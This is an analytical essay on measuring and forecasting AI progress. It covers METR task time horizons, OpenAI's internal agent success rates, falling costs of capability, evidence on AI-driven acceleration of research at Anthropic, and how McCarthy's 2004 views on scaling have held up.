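METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score a computer can check, and most office work has neither. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents complete research tasks that its staff give them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those rates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

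| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

If about seven months separate the columns, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks they usually failed, but only slightly more dependable on short ones. The curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of those tasks. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

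The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

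Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task. Naam accepts that someone who knows the area might be up to ten times faster, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher ten minutes could take well over an hour on METR's scale. After that allowance, the benchmarks still give horizons three or four times too long.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay forecasts by about 20 months, since 33 is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. If he is right, a forecaster cannot simply shift METR's line by a couple of years. Four months is a short period, though, and the 50% horizons in the table are more favourable.

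Other recent tests also found that models do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

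*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

These results limit what can be concluded from time horizons, which measure progress on well-specified software tasks. That progress has been rapid and exponential. No comparable series exists for judgement, so nobody knows whether it is doubling more slowly, improving in some other way, or unable to improve without a new training method.

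### The price of a fixed capability

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in *The Price of Progress*, a paper from the same year, that the price was falling only five- to tenfold a year. The price halves about every two months at Epoch AI's median rate, and every four to five months at the MIT rate.

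The two studies priced different things. Epoch AI compared what companies charge per token (a short piece of text), while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole benchmark. The difference matters because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. For someone who can recognise a good result and try again after a bad one, the cost of a completed task is

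price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

A cheaper token does not help much if the model needs ten times as many.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so the new model must have used less than half as many tokens. On another of OpenAI's tests, it wrote 22% fewer tokens, which together with the price cut would make it about 38% cheaper. Depending on the test, the new model therefore looks about 1.6 times or more than three times as economical, and OpenAI chose and ran these comparisons itself.

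Falling prices are a gain in efficiency, but they can also raise output, because people can spend the savings on harder problems or more attempts. OpenAI's researchers seem to be doing this, since the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at public prices in October, up from $1,500 in September.

### Whether the pace is increasing

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns requires the rate of improvement to rise. The ECI can measure whether it does, even though it can't show that one model is twice as intelligent as another. Similarly, calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C makes no sense, but a room can warm twice as fast today as it did yesterday.

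METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for such a change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing training computation more quickly, and thought that most of the acceleration came from researchers' use of AI.

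Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, which allows for more kinds of error. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

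Outsiders can't check most of the argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much".

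Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's about training computation, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

The industry as a whole shows much less acceleration. OpenAI reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two indexes may not match exactly.

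A steady rise on the ECI is still compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. By Naam's account, about five ECI points have gone with each doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes

14 ÷ 5 = 2.8

doublings a year, or one about every four months. As in chess, the same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on another.

None of these trends is a law. If the horizon had doubled every 197 days from McCarthy's lecture in 2004 until it reached GPT-2's two seconds in 2019, it would have started at about nine billionths of a second, which is shorter than any human task. Either the trend began much later or the measure does not apply to earlier programs, and in both cases nobody in 2004 could have used it to forecast anything.

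### Whether more computing power was enough

McCarthy had also said "No" to the idea that faster computers or bigger neural nets would be enough. But he wrote in his slides that neural nets "should work eventually", though they would need a more general approach. He allowed that a learning system might reach human level without its builders coming to understand how to represent knowledge.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 share the same basic design, but by common estimates GPT-4 was trained with roughly 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the time horizon rose about a hundredfold, from two seconds to three and a half minutes. Computation doubled about 13 times and the horizon fewer than seven times, so the horizon doubled about once for every two doublings of computation. Better training data and methods contributed, but much of the gain came from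 making the same kind of network larger. Anyone who took McCarthy's "No" to mean that bigger networks would achieve little would have been badly wrong.

But the networks of 2004 would not have been enough. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI compared Transformers with LSTMs, a type of network from 1997. The two predicted words near the start of a passage about equally well. The LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after fewer than a hundred tokens of the passage, while the Transformers' predictions kept improving. A program that can't use text from a page earlier will struggle with a long task, however large the program is.

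Another important idea was to have models reason in text before answering, and developers now use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how models perform without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was only about three minutes, and the horizon without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019. These benchmarks differ from METR's software tasks, so the results can't be compared exactly. Still, the gap between three minutes and the many hours measured on METR's tasks suggests that progress would have been much slower with larger networks alone.

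Go is a good test of McCarthy's reasoning because he used it as an example in the same lecture. He thought Go programs were far weaker than chess programs because researchers had hardly begun to work out how a program could analyse parts of the board separately and then combine the results. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against themselves. This required new ideas as well as far more computing power, but not the theory McCarthy wanted.

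McCarthy would probably have disputed whether attention or reinforcement learning from written reasoning is "fundamental". He listed several things a human-level system must do, such as taking in new facts without a person redesigning it and revising its own concepts without human help. Language models routinely take in new facts within a conversation. Whether they can revise their own concepts without help is more doubtful, since most lasting changes to them still come from training that people plan.

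So far, people have also supplied most of the new ideas. According to the Russian report, when OpenAI asked its researchers about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial training had developed ideas together with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.
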